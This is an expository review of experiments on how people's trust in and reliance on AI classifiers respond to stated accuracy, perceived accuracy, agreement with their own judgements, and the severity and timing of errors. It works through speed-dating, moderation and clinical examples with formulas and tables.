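If people ignore a stated accuracy because they don't understand it, explaining it should help. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) tested this in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* with 281 people, who decided whether to approve ten loan applications. They judged each application first on their own and then again with a system's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read that figure with an analogy comparing the system's reliability to that of the AstraZeneca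 covid vaccine, five-day weather forecasts or French train timetables.

Neither the stated accuracy figure nor the analogies significantly changed how often participants followed the system. Final decisions were 54% correct with the recommendation alone, 55% with the figure and 48% with an analogy. Participants in all three groups would have scored 70% by accepting every recommendation.

These results conflict less with the speed-dating experiments than they first appear to. A stated accuracy of 75% is close to the levels that made little difference there. He and colleagues read those experiments as showing that even a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% raised agreement only from about 75% to 80%. They also chose their sample size to detect a medium effect, about as large as the biggest effect of stated accuracy in the earlier experiments, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

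Participants' comments suggest why the analogies didn't help. Some knew nothing about French trains. One usually distrusted weather forecasts and therefore distrusted the system too. Of the 57 people who disliked their analogy, 14 said the percentage was clear enough without it. The researchers suspect that the analogies made the risk of error more vivid and that people then fell back on their own judgement, which they overrated. But the researchers did not measure how good participants thought their own judgement was, and the analogy group did not follow the system significantly less than the others.

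In a follow-up, 248 people saw all three analogies in turn and relied on the AI about equally with each. Because everyone received analogies, this experiment could not show whether receiving one makes decisions worse.

### Perceived accuracy

Perceived accuracy is the user's estimate of how often the classifier is right. People can estimate a classifier's accuracy well if they learn every outcome. In the glass-factory follow-up, participants updated their estimate with a slider after each glass. Their average estimates for the seven monitors differed clearly by the fifth glass and were stable by about the 25th. For the least accurate monitors, however, the estimates were still more than 10 percentage points off.

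When users aren't told the right answers, they have to judge each output for themselves. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) measured how accurate a classifier seems to users in this situation. The sentences it used came from people describing either a jacket or a laptop they wanted to buy, so the correct labels were certain. The 225 participants saw 30 sentences, each labelled "jacket" or "laptop", and said whether they thought each label was right, without receiving feedback. At the end, they estimated how many of the 30 labels had been correct. Perceived accuracy was this estimate divided by 30.

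A separate group had sorted the sentences by difficulty. "It needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too" is easy, but "I am going to buy a new cheap one" could describe either product. The researchers then scripted three classifiers that each made eight errors on the same 30 sentences but differed in how difficult the misclassified sentences were. Two other classifiers made no errors.

| Classifier's errors | Actual accuracy | Labels participants accepted | Perceived accuracy |
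|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, on easy sentences | 73% | 64% | 66% |
| Eight, on difficult sentences | 73% | 79% | 73% |
| Eight, on ambiguous sentences | 73% | 86% | 78% |
| None, sentences of mixed difficulty | 100% | 89% | 82% |
| None, easy sentences only | 100% | 99% | 95% |

The first three classifiers seemed unequally accurate because people noticed some errors and missed others. When the errors were on ambiguous sentences, only two of the ten labels on those sentences were correct, yet participants accepted 67% of them. Several people said they agreed with the label when they were unsure. The group that saw obvious errors accepted 64% of the labels and estimated the accuracy at 66%, so noticing the errors is enough to explain their low estimate. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that obvious errors also come to mind more easily when people make their final estimate, which may be true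 as well.

Hard cases can make even a perfect classifier seem less accurate. With sentences of mixed difficulty, participants accepted 89% of the flawless classifier's labels but estimated that only 82% were right, perhaps because they remembered labels they had accepted with doubts. The 95% estimate for easy sentences may be slightly low because two attention checks looked like ordinary sentences and told participants to answer "no", which could have left an impression of errors.

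The participants didn't know whether a person or a machine had produced the labels, and knowing might change their estimates. Still, the experiment suggests that a classifier that flags birthday greetings will seem worse to moderators than one that makes the same number of mistakes on sarcasm. The kind of error may matter too. Papenmeier and colleagues cite a study of an assistant that looked for meeting requests in emails. A version that avoided misses seemed more accurate than one that avoided false alarms.

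A developer could make a classifier seem more accurate by replacing obvious errors with subtle ones. Papenmeier and colleagues warn that training classifiers to seem accurate could mislead users into relying on them too much. Users who get no feedback on a classifier's accuracy also judge its accuracy partly by how often it agrees with them, but accuracy feedback can cancel this effect.

### How little a short trial reveals

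Even a user who learns the truth about every case can be misled by a short trial. Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of posts in the long run, and a moderator tries it on ten. If each post is an independent draw, the probability that it gets exactly k of them right is

P(k) = [10! / (k! × (10 − k)!)] × 0.8^k × 0.2^(10 − k)

The probabilities from k = 0 to k = 6 add up to 0.12, so about one moderator in eight would see the classifier get six or fewer out of ten right and might well conclude that it is only 60% accurate. The opposite mistake is also common, since a classifier that is 60% accurate gets at least eight out of ten right about 17% of the time.

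Longer trials are more informative, but the margin of error shrinks slowly:

| Cases in the trial | Chance that an 80% accurate classifier gets 60% or fewer right | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | ±25 points |
| 20 | 3% | ±18 points |
| 50 | 0.1% | ±11 points |
| 100 | Less than 0.001% | ±8 points |

Measuring a classifier's accuracy to within five percentage points takes about 250 cases. Comparing two classifiers is even harder. If a moderator tries an 80% accurate classifier and a 90% accurate one on ten separate posts each, the 80% classifier will do at least as well as the other about 38% of the time.

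Participants in the first speed-dating experiment saw that the model had got 16 of 20 dates right. If those dates had been a random sample, the result would have been compatible with a long-run accuracy of about 58% to 92%, a range that includes stated accuracies of both 70% and 90%. The stated figures came from 500 held-out cases, although participants read only that the dataset was large. If the new dates resembled the old ones, the best estimate for a model with a stated accuracy of 90% would combine both sets of results, giving (450 + 16) / 520, or 89.6%. The 20 new cases should therefore hardly have changed participants' estimates of the model's accuracy, yet the stated figure lost most of its influence after participants saw them.

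Giving a short record that much weight makes sense if the user suspects, often reasonably, that the new cases differ from the test data. Otherwise it can lead people to give up on a good classifier after an unlucky start. Yin and colleagues recommend that designers tell users how uncertain a short record is and describe the data behind the stated accuracy, so that users can judge whether it applies to their own cases.

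## Agreement between the user and the classifier

Some moderators receive neither an accuracy figure for the classifier nor feedback on which verdicts were right. They can still judge a post themselves and then see whether the classifier agrees. Agreement here means how often the user's own judgement, made before seeing the output, matches the classifier's. This differs from the agreement fraction, which counts final decisions.

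People also judge one another by whether they agree. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) describes research on "naive realism", the tendency to assume that one sees things as they are and that people who disagree are uninformed or biased. Comparing a classifier's decisions with one's own can be a good way to check it, but only under conditions that users rarely know are met.

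### What agreement reveals about accuracy

Suppose a moderator sorts posts into harassment and not harassment and is right with probability a, while the classifier is right with probability c. With only two categories, the two agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give. If their errors are independent, so that the classifier is no more likely to fail on the posts that the moderator gets wrong than on any others, then

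P(agree) = ac + (1 − a)(1 − c)

If each is right 80% of the time, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of posts. A moderator who knows their own accuracy can run the calculation backwards:

c = [P(agree) − (1 − a)] / (2a − 1)

With 68% agreement and a = 0.8, this gives 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8, which is correct. But the answer depends heavily on how accurate the moderator thinks they are:

| Accuracy the moderator assumes for themselves | Classifier accuracy implied by 68% agreement |
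|---|---|
| 70% | 95% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 100% | 68% |

Moderators who think they are infallible count every disagreement as the classifier's error, so they estimate its accuracy at 68%. Their estimate is too low by (1 − a)(2c − 1), where a is the moderators' accuracy and c is the classifier's, which is 12 percentage points here. The shortfall grows with the classifier's accuracy and reaches 20 points for a perfect classifier.

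The formula also shows why agreement is more informative about a classifier's accuracy on cases that the user finds easy. For a user who is right 95% of the time, replacing a 60% accurate classifier with a 90% accurate one raises agreement from 59% to 86%. For a user who is right 60% of the time, the same improvement raises it only from 52% to 58%, which would be hard to notice. A user who is right half the time agrees with every classifier on half of the cases, so they can't use agreement to judge a classifier's accuracy.

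Chance adds further error. Over 100 posts, an agreement rate of 68% has a margin of error of about nine points. Dividing by 2a − 1 = 0.6 gives a margin of about 15 points for the estimate of the classifier's accuracy, even if the moderator knows their own accuracy exactly.

### Shared mistakes

The classifier's errors are often not independent of the user's. Classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and a moderator may have the same blind spots as the labellers. If the labellers and the moderator all mistake friendly insults between teenagers for harassment, the classifier will probably flag those insults and the moderator will approve the flags.

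A moderator who judges 80 of 100 posts correctly might compare two classifiers. The first makes the same 20 mistakes as the moderator and 20 more. The second makes five mistakes, all on posts that the moderator judges correctly.

| Per 100 posts | Classifier that shares the moderator's mistakes | Classifier with different mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 60 | 95 |
| Agreement with the moderator | 80 | 75 |
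| Moderator's mistakes it could correct | 20 − 20 = 0 | 20 |
| Disagreements in which the moderator is right | 20 | 5 |

If the moderator judged the classifiers only by how often they agreed with her, she would prefer the one that is right 60% of the time. That classifier would never help her, because it is wrong whenever it disagrees with her.

Very high agreement between a moderator and a classifier can be a warning sign. A perfect classifier would agree with an 80% accurate moderator on only about 80% of posts, and a less accurate one would agree on fewer if its errors were independent of the moderator's. Agreement well above 80% therefore suggests that the two share mistakes, but a moderator would notice this only if they knew their own accuracy.

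### Equal accuracy, unequal agreement

To find out whether people judge classifiers by agreement, Lu and Yin needed models that were equally accurate but agreed with people to different degrees. They used the same speed-dating task as Yin's 2019 experiments on stated and observed accuracy. In a pilot, 315 participants each predicted the outcomes of 20 dates from a pool of 214 and rated their confidence. Lu and Yin then chose 20 dates for which participants were confident in their predictions and at least 80% had given the same answer. The majority answer was right for 14 dates and wrong for six.

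Three scripted models gave the popular answer on 100%, 70% and 40% of the 20 dates. Each model departed from the popular answer equally often when it was right and when it was wrong, so all three models were right on 14 dates. They also predicted equally often that the person wanted a second date.

The first experiment randomly assigned 301 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk to one of the three models. For each date, participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and then made a final choice. They never learned any outcomes. They saw the 20 confident dates first, then ten that people in the pilot had felt unsure about. All three models made identical predictions for these ten, so any difference in how participants used the predictions had to come from their earlier experience.

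Participants' first answers matched the three models' predictions 90%, 67% and 45% of the time. As Lu and Yin had hypothesised, people relied more on a model that had agreed with them more. Prior agreement accounted for 2.4% of the variation in agreement fraction (F(2, 298) = 3.67, p = 0.027) and 3.4% of the variation in switch fraction (F(2, 298) = 5.24, p = 0.006). These effects were statistically significant but modest, and smaller than those of stated accuracy in the first of the 2019 experiments. In pairwise comparisons, the significant difference was between the models with the highest and lowest agreement (d = 0.34, p = 0.037 for the agreement fraction; d = 0.49, p = 0.004 for the switch fraction).

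Agreement made people more willing to follow the model without making them better at choosing when to follow it. On the final ten dates, people whose model had agreed with them more often were more likely to switch to its correct predictions (p = 0.005), but they also ended up agreeing more often with its wrong ones (p = 0.008). They rated the model more accurate, competent, reliable and understandable, and reported more faith and trust in it (p < 0.001 for each).

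Participants favoured the model that could help them least. It repeated all six mistakes that most people made with confidence. The model with the lowest agreement could have corrected those mistakes, since it got those six dates right and missed six others that most people got right. People who were right on about 70% of the dates should also have been suspicious of a model that agreed with them on 90%, but they had no way of knowing how often they were right.

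If people who get no feedback judge advice by whether it agrees with them, they should struggle to tell good advice from bad when both agree with them equally often. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, one chatbot argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations and another argued for the wrong answer, but each agreed with the participant twice. Participants who got no feedback relied on the two chatbots equally, possibly for this reason.

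The paper contrasts this with a 2021 study by Pescetelli and Yeung, in which people could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback, apparently because they came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them. The paper suggests that fixing the level of agreement removed this source of information. That explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not vary agreement to test it, and people might learn little about a fluent chatbot's accuracy from four conversations anyway.

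### Once people know the accuracy

Lu and Yin expected agreement to matter even after people had learned how accurate the model was. Their second experiment, with 466 new participants, used the same 20 dates that people judged confidently, but four different models. Two models agreed with the popular answer on 80% of these dates and two on 50%. Within each pair, one model was right on 80% of the dates and the other on 50%. Participants saw the model's accuracy on those dates before judging the ten uncertain ones.

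This time the results did not support the hypothesis. The accuracy figure affected both the agreement fraction (F(1, 462) = 17.69, p < 0.001, d = 0.39) and the switch fraction (F(1, 462) = 12.28, p < 0.001, d = 0.32), but the level of agreement had no significant main effect on either.

However, the effect of agreement on the switch fraction depended on the model's accuracy (interaction F(1, 462) = 4.80, p = 0.029). For models that were right half the time, agreement seemed to make little difference. For models that were right 80% of the time, people relied slightly less on the one that had agreed with them more, though this difference was not significant by itself (p = 0.166).

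Lu and Yin suggest that people who often disagree with a model, and then learn that it is accurate, begin to doubt themselves. The agreement formula supports this reading because it is symmetric in the user's and the classifier's accuracy. A user who knows that c = 0.8 can therefore calculate their own accuracy from the level of agreement. Agreement of 50% implies that the user is right only half the time and should defer to the model, while agreement of 80% implies that the user is always right and doesn't need it. If c = 0.5, agreement doesn't depend on the user's accuracy, which is consistent with the lack of any clear effect for the less accurate models. Participants probably didn't do this algebra, but they may have reasoned in roughly the same way.

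Among people who learned that their model was 80% accurate, those who had agreed with it more did not rely on it more in their choices. They still rated it as more competent, reliable and understandable, and reported marginally more trust in it.

The second experiment does not prove that an accuracy figure cancels the effect of agreement on reliance. With 466 people, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations between the two levels of agreement. But those levels were only 30 points apart, compared with 60 points between the extremes in the first experiment. If the effect had shrunk in proportion, to between 0.17 and 0.25 standard deviations, the researchers could easily have missed it. Everyone in the second experiment also saw an accuracy figure, so comparing it with the first means comparing people recruited for separate studies.

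### Confidence in the cases where they agree and disagree

In both experiments, people felt sure of their answers on the first 20 dates. Moderators also see posts they are unsure about, and the formula implies that agreement on those should count for less. Lu and Yin therefore ran a third experiment. They hypothesized that people rely more on a model after agreeing with it on cases they are confident about, and less after disagreeing with it on such cases.

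Participants began with 12 dates. The model gave the popular answer on eight and the opposite answer on four, and it was right on ten. The experiment had four groups, which varied in whether people felt confident about six of the eight agreements and whether they felt confident about all four disagreements. As before, nobody learned any outcomes. The experiment measured reliance using ten uncertain dates, for which everyone saw the same predictions.

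The study collected valid data from 402 people, whose first answers matched the model on an average of 6.6 to 8.3 of the 12 dates, depending on the group. To even out these differences, Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 people who had agreed with the model on eight dates or fewer. This weakens the evidence, because selecting people by something that happened after random assignment can make the groups no longer comparable.

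Neither hypothesis held across the board. Instead, the two kinds of confidence interacted, for both the agreement fraction (F(1, 304) = 4.93, p = 0.027) and the switch fraction (F(1, 304) = 7.66, p = 0.006):

| | Unsure when they disagreed | Confident when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Confident when they agreed | Higher reliance | Significantly lower reliance |
| Unsure when they agreed | No significant difference | No significant difference |

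The table compares the two groups within each row. Confident disagreement reduced reliance only among people who had also agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about (p = 0.005 for the agreement fraction and 0.002 for the switch fraction). The size of the effect is uncertain because the published effect sizes for these two differences, 0.28 and 0.27, are too small for their p-values. With about 77 people per group, they would give p-values of 0.08 or more.

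Participants' estimates of accuracy help explain the pattern. People who had been unsure when they agreed with the model rated both its accuracy and their own lower. People who had been confident when they disagreed rated the model's accuracy lower but their own higher. The gap between the two estimates varied across the groups much as reliance did. This suggests that people consider whether the model is better than they are, as they also seemed to do in the 2019 experiments when they compared its observed accuracy with their own.

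Based on the bottom row of the table, Lu and Yin warn that a new moderator who feels unsure about most posts may not be alarmed when the classifier contradicts them on one of the few they are sure about. An obvious mistake that would put off an experienced colleague might not change how much the newcomer relies on the classifier.

### From familiar cases to unfamiliar ones

Users most need a classifier on cases they can't judge themselves, where they learn little from whether it agrees with them. They may test it on cases they know and assume it does equally well on the rest. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, tested this with 300 people, half of whom identified shapes while the other half identified animals.

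A simulated AI named pictures of animals and shapes, and participants said whether they thought each name was right, without getting feedback. Some pictures showed familiar things, such as a horse or a circle. Others showed obscure animals, such as a markhor, or shapes that the researchers had invented and given names like "Pyrangle". Participants' answers were right 99.7% of the time for familiar shapes and 90% for familiar animals, but only about half the time for unfamiliar shapes and animals. On familiar pictures, therefore, users' agreement with the AI was nearly the same as the AI's accuracy.

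Each unfamiliar picture followed a familiar one, and when the AI had named the familiar picture correctly, people were more likely to accept its answer for the unfamiliar one. For shapes, a correct answer multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.6, so someone who would otherwise accept half of the AI's answers would accept about 62%. For animals, the published odds ratio is 1.56, but the coefficient behind it (0.576) implies 1.78. Either figure is similar to the one for shapes, and both effects were highly significant (p < 0.001).

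Participants described the same habit, and several said that the AI's answer on the previous familiar picture affected whether they believed its next answer. However, the statistics cannot separate the effect of the last familiar picture from the effect of the AI's whole record. The AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten, so a mistake on a familiar picture usually came amid many other mistakes.

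Extending trust in this way was sensible here because when the AI was more accurate on one kind of picture, it was also more accurate on the other. This may not hold outside the laboratory. A moderator who reads only English, for example, might trust a classifier on Swahili posts because it does well on English ones, even though it does badly on Swahili. Pareek and colleagues recommend letting users test an AI on familiar cases only where its accuracy on them is representative of its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Users cannot check this themselves, so the developer has to.

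### Clinicians checking a model against themselves

Interviews suggest that professionals also judge a model by whether it agrees with them. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with five psychologists who screen patients for an online clinic in Denmark. The psychologists tried a model that reads patients' questionnaire answers and predicts which of four treatments they need, such as treatment for depression or panic disorder. They saw no data on how often it was right. One said there was no reason to distrust the model because everything fitted with their own clinical judgement. Another trusted it more after it agreed with them, but immediately questioned that reasoning: "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well".

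That doubt was well founded, because the model had learned from 1,068 past patients whose "correct" treatment was the one the clinic's psychologists had chosen. A model trained to reproduce a team's decisions tends to agree with that team, including on its shared mistakes. The psychologists could take the model's agreement as evidence that it had learned how their clinic screens patients, but not as evidence that the clinic screens them well.

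Disagreement did not always reduce psychologists' trust in the model. In one of the four invented cases, the patient's questionnaire totals were all low, and several psychologists were unsure what to recommend. The model predicted a specific phobia and showed that the patient had reported one, which some of the psychologists had overlooked. They could confirm this in the record, so the model's different answer gave them a reason to trust it. One psychologist later disagreed with another prediction but said that this did not reduce their trust. Kelly and colleagues describe trust in such cases as suspended while the clinician compares the two judgements. They also warn that early agreement may encourage confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes.

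*Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease* (Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews held in the Netherlands in 2020 and 2021 with 11 cardiologists and 20 patients about a planned tool for ruling out coronary artery disease. Eight of the cardiologists expected the tool to clarify or verify their own analysis. Some said they would rely on it if it confirmed their intuitions, and one would always overrule it if they had a gut feeling that something was wrong. A few patients judged the tool by whether its result would match how ill they felt.

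These were predictions about a tool that nobody had yet used in practice, and both interview studies were small. Still, the cardiologists' plan could go wrong. Drogt and colleagues cite research in which practitioners often regarded coronary disease as mainly a male condition, which made timely diagnosis harder for women. A classifier without that bias would disagree most with the cardiologists who have it, so by their own test they would have the most reason to distrust it.

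### The cost of trusting a classifier that agrees

Users can reasonably judge a classifier by how often it agrees with them if they are usually right, know roughly how often, and have no reason to think that the classifier shares their mistakes. For example, an experienced moderator who sees a new classifier flag a string of birthday greetings learns something important about it without any official figures. But this check misleads users who overrate their own accuracy, and it leads users to underrate most the classifiers whose strengths differ from their own. A classifier can improve a decision only when it disagrees with the user and is right, but the user will count that disagreement against it unless they find out that it was right.

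*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) studied this drawback in experiments with 901 people. Participants guessed whether faces belonged to people over 21, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters wanted a second date. The decision aids that helped them were equally accurate, but some erred on cases most people find hard, others on cases most people find easy, and others at random.

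People rated the aids with humanlike errors as more useful, accurate and predictable, and were more likely to accept their advice when it contradicted their own judgment. They preferred these aids even though they had seen the right answers to the first 25 cases. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, by contrast, agreement had no clear effect on reliance once people saw a single accuracy figure. The results may differ because feedback on each case reveals absurd mistakes, while an overall figure does not.

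The preference was partly rational. Half of the aids were only as accurate as a majority vote of earlier participants, and among these, the aid with humanlike errors was in effect a majority vote. Disagreeing with it meant disagreeing with most other people, which is a fair reason to reconsider.

Aids with unfamiliar errors still influenced decisions more overall, because they disagreed with people far more often and so had more chances to change their minds. They also improved people's accuracy slightly more. But Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that these aids fell further short of the improvement they could have produced, because people were less willing to accept advice that contradicted their own judgment. Users would trust a classifier more when it disagreed with them if it were built to match their errors, but they would lose much of the benefit of a second opinion.

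Other people's agreement with a classifier also affects users' reliance on it whether it is right or wrong. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), participants saw an AI's recommendation together with second opinions from human peers or another AI. When the second opinions agreed with the AI less often, people followed its wrong recommendations less (p = 0.002) but also rejected more of its right ones (p = 0.038). Disagreement made people more sceptical of the AI in general, with no significant change in appropriate reliance.

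Users can get more from their disagreements by having someone check them. Where the user and the classifier agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those cases cannot make one more accurate than the other. The whole difference comes from the cases where they disagree:

c − a = (disagreements where the classifier is right − disagreements where the user is right) / all cases

For any set of cases with known answers, the difference in accuracy between a user and a classifier depends only on the cases where they disagree, whether or not their errors are independent. Suppose a moderator and a classifier disagree on 25 of 100 posts, and a panel of senior reviewers finds that the classifier was right on 20 of those and the moderator on the other five. The classifier was then 15 percentage points more accurate across the 100 posts, and the panel needed to review only 25 of them. To learn how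 accurate either one is, the panel would also have to review some of the 75 posts on which the two agreed.

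## How errors change trust over time

Two moderators can each see a classifier make one mistake in 14 posts and trust it differently afterward. One might see it flag a birthday card as graphic violence on the last post of a shift, while the other sees it flag a borderline joke on their first morning. The classifier was equally accurate for both, so any difference in their trust must come from how people weigh particular errors and how quickly later successes make up for them.

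### One mistake in 14 images

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested how the severity and timing of a single error affect trust. Their 364 participants each saw 14 AI-labelled images, said whether they agreed with each label, and then saw the correct label. Some played a military operator looking for security risks on a battlefield, and others a social media moderator protecting children aged 13 to 17.

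The classifier made one false positive for most participants and no error for the rest. The false positive came on the first image, the last image or a random one in between, and it was either severe or mild, according to ratings by 117 other people. There were 16 groups, from two settings, two levels of severity and four timings, counting no error as a timing. At the end, a 12-item questionnaire measured trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

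| | Error on first image | Error at a random point | Error on last image | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Mild | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Trust was lowest, at 2.72, among people who saw a severe error on the last image. A mild error made almost no difference, whichever image it appeared on. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

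Freel and colleagues found significant effects of error severity (F(1, 348) = 4.28, p = 0.039) and timing (F(3, 348) = 6.90, p < 0.001). The two also interacted significantly (F(3, 348) = 4.34, p = 0.005), so the effect of timing depended on how severe the error was. Setting had no significant main effect (p = 0.12).

The published effect sizes don't all fit these tests. The paper gives a partial eta squared of 0.04 for severity, but the reported F implies 4.28 / (4.28 + 348) = 0.012, which is close to the conventional threshold for a small effect. The average scores, 3.03 with severe errors and 3.27 with mild ones, do fit a value of about 0.04. The software probably tested severity by comparing only two of the 16 groups, as some statistical programs do by default, instead of averaging over all of them. The other figures in the published analysis are consistent with this. If so, the p-value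 for setting also comes from a single pair of groups. The published effect size for setting, 0.02, would be statistically significant with 364 people, so setting may have mattered after all.

A late, severe error probably damages trust in both the military and social media settings that Freel and colleagues studied. Compared with seeing no error, such an error lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military setting (p = 0.0003) and by 0.55 points in the social media setting (p = 0.34). These p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons. The study's 16 groups can form 120 pairs, and if the correction covered all of them, 0.34 corresponds to about 0.003 uncorrected. Freel and colleagues conclude that people forgave late, severe errors more readily in the social media setting, but the combined effect of severity and timing did not differ detectably between the settings (p = 0.58).

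The evidence for an effect of timing is weaker than the evidence for an effect of severity. When Freel and colleagues left out the people who had seen no error, severity (p = 0.043) and timing (p = 0.047) remained significant, but the interaction weakened to p = 0.08. Part of the original interaction had come from a presumably chance difference between the error-free groups, where people assigned to "severe" errors scored 3.40 and people assigned to "mild" ones scored 3.26. The most direct comparison for timing is between a severe error on the last image (2.72) and one on the first (2.98), and the paper does not list this difference as significant.

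### False alarms and misses

*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites several studies from 2005 to 2011 in which false positives (called false alarms in research on warning systems) harmed trust and performance more than misses did. One reason may be that users discover more false alarms than misses. For example, moderators who review only flagged posts rarely learn of a miss.

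Most of those studies used difficult detection tasks, where users could not easily spot the system's mistakes. In a 2006 study, Madhavan and colleagues made misses and false alarms easy to see, and the two had similar effects on trust.

Whether a false positive or a missed detection is worse can also depend on the consequences. If a driverless train mistakes a bush for a person, it brakes unnecessarily and runs late, but if it fails to detect a person, it may kill them. In moderation, a false positive on a harmless joke wastes a few seconds if the moderator catches it, while a missed threat could put someone in danger. Freel and colleagues studied only false positives, partly because people in their preliminary tests had reacted differently to the two kinds of error.

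An AI can also miss a problem and raise a false alarm on the same case. In a 2024 fault-detection study by Müller and colleagues, an AI sometimes missed a real fault while highlighting an area that was fine. This did more harm than the separate effects of misses and false alarms added together. The equivalent in content moderation would be a classifier that leaves a threat online and flags the victim's reply.

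A platform that lowers its classifier's threshold gets fewer misses and more false alarms. Whether moderators then trust the classifier less depends on which errors they see, how obvious those errors are, and how serious their consequences are.

### Early errors and late errors

Psychologists have found that people sometimes give extra weight to the latest information they receive (recency) and sometimes to first impressions (primacy). Both effects appear in research on robots. Freel and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a robot that failed at the end of a task lost more trust than one that failed earlier, and a 2017 study in which severe errors reduced trust more when they came at the start.

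Studies of AI advice also seem to conflict, but they measured different things. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people evaluated 14 legal cases before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. Their self-reported trust fell after both early and late errors but soon recovered. Their reliance on the advice fell significantly only after early errors, and also recovered. *When Algorithms Err* (2023), which reports two experiments, found that an early error caused a large, lasting drop in reliance, while a late error had a smaller, temporary effect. Timing made no significant difference when users had more control over how to use the predictions.

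In a student project that the Berlin University Alliance published in 2025, people reported less trust after a late error than after an early one, but the timing did not significantly affect how much weight they gave the AI's advice.

Early errors therefore seem to reduce reliance more than late errors do, while late errors do more damage to trust ratings collected at the end. The effect on ratings may partly reflect when researchers ask for them. In the experiment by Freel and colleagues, people who saw an error on the last image rated their trust before seeing any more correct labels. Those who saw an error on the first image had since seen 13 correct labels, and one of them wrote that the classifier had gone from a bad tool to a surprisingly good one. With only one rating at the end, researchers can't tell whether late errors are more damaging or were just more recent when people gave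 their ratings.

A platform that surveyed its moderators once a month would have the same problem, because a bad error the day before the survey could hide weeks of good performance. Freel and colleagues also warn that designers could inflate trust by ending sessions with correct outputs, though they did not test this.

Trust does not always recover as quickly as it did in the legal cases. In a study described by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2025), people rated a language model's answers to trivia questions. Their trust in the model dropped immediately after an error, then recovered far more slowly than their ratings of individual answers' reliability. The researchers tried three ways to soften the error's effect, but trust recovered equally slowly with all of them.

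Researchers know little about how reliance changes after errors in risky situations. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies, of which only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to AI errors. In that study, reliance fell less than trust ratings did.

### How one case changes trust

In 1992, Lee and Moray tracked how trust changes by having people run a simulated pasteurisation plant and rate their trust after each of 60 trials over three days. Participants could control the pumps and heater themselves or leave them on automatic. Their trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and fell sharply after faults on trials 26 and 40.

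*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) used an image-recognition aid that failed more often, with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability. 75 participants first saw 150 pictures for two seconds each. In each of 40 later trials, they picked which of two pictures they had seen before, received the aid's recommendation and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was right and rated their trust in the aid.

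Failures changed trust more than successes did. The effect of each also depended on how things turned out:

- Trust fell further after a failure if the participant's final answer was wrong.
- It fell slightly further after a failure if the participant's first answer had been right, though this difference was only marginally significant.
- It rose more after a success if the participant's first answer had been wrong.

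A moderator who catches a false flag may lose less trust in the classifier than one who approves the same flag and later hears from an angry user, even though the classifier made the same mistake in both cases. Psychologists call this tendency to judge a decision by its consequences outcome bias.

These combinations depended on participants' own answers, so Yang and colleagues could not assign them at random. For example, a wrong first answer is more likely on a hard pair of pictures, so trial difficulty may explain some of the differences.

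### A running count of successes and failures

A user's trust can be modelled as a running count of good and bad experiences. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model of this kind for people working with robots, and it applies equally well to a classifier. Let s be the total weight of the successes a user has seen and f the total weight of the failures. Both start above zero, to represent what the user believed beforehand. Then

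trust = s / (s + f)

Each success adds a fixed amount to s, and each failure adds a fixed amount to f. Statisticians would describe trust here as a Beta distribution, which is used for quantities between 0 and 1, and the fraction is its mean.

Most people give a classifier's failures more weight than its successes. Trust can be modeled as s / (s + f), where s and f are the weighted totals of successes and failures. A moderator with s = 8 and f = 2 has a trust of 8 / 10 = 0.80. If each failure adds 3 to f, one wrong flag lowers that trust to 8 / 13 = 0.62. If each success adds 1 to s, it then takes 12 correct verdicts to bring trust back to 0.80, since (8 + 12) / (13 + 12) = 0.80.

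In general, the number of successes needed to make up for one failure is

(weight of a failure / weight of a success) × (s / f)

where s and f are the totals before the failure. With the same weights, a moderator whose trust was 0.90 would need 27 successes to recover, and one whose trust was 0.50 would need three. Past experience doesn't change that number, but it does change how far trust falls:

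| | s and f before the failure | Trust before | Trust after one failure | Successes needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New user | 1.6 and 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 12 |
| User with some experience | 8 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 12 |
| Long-standing user | 80 and 20 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 12 |

This fits the finding that early errors reduce reliance more than late ones. A new user has little evidence to set against the failure.

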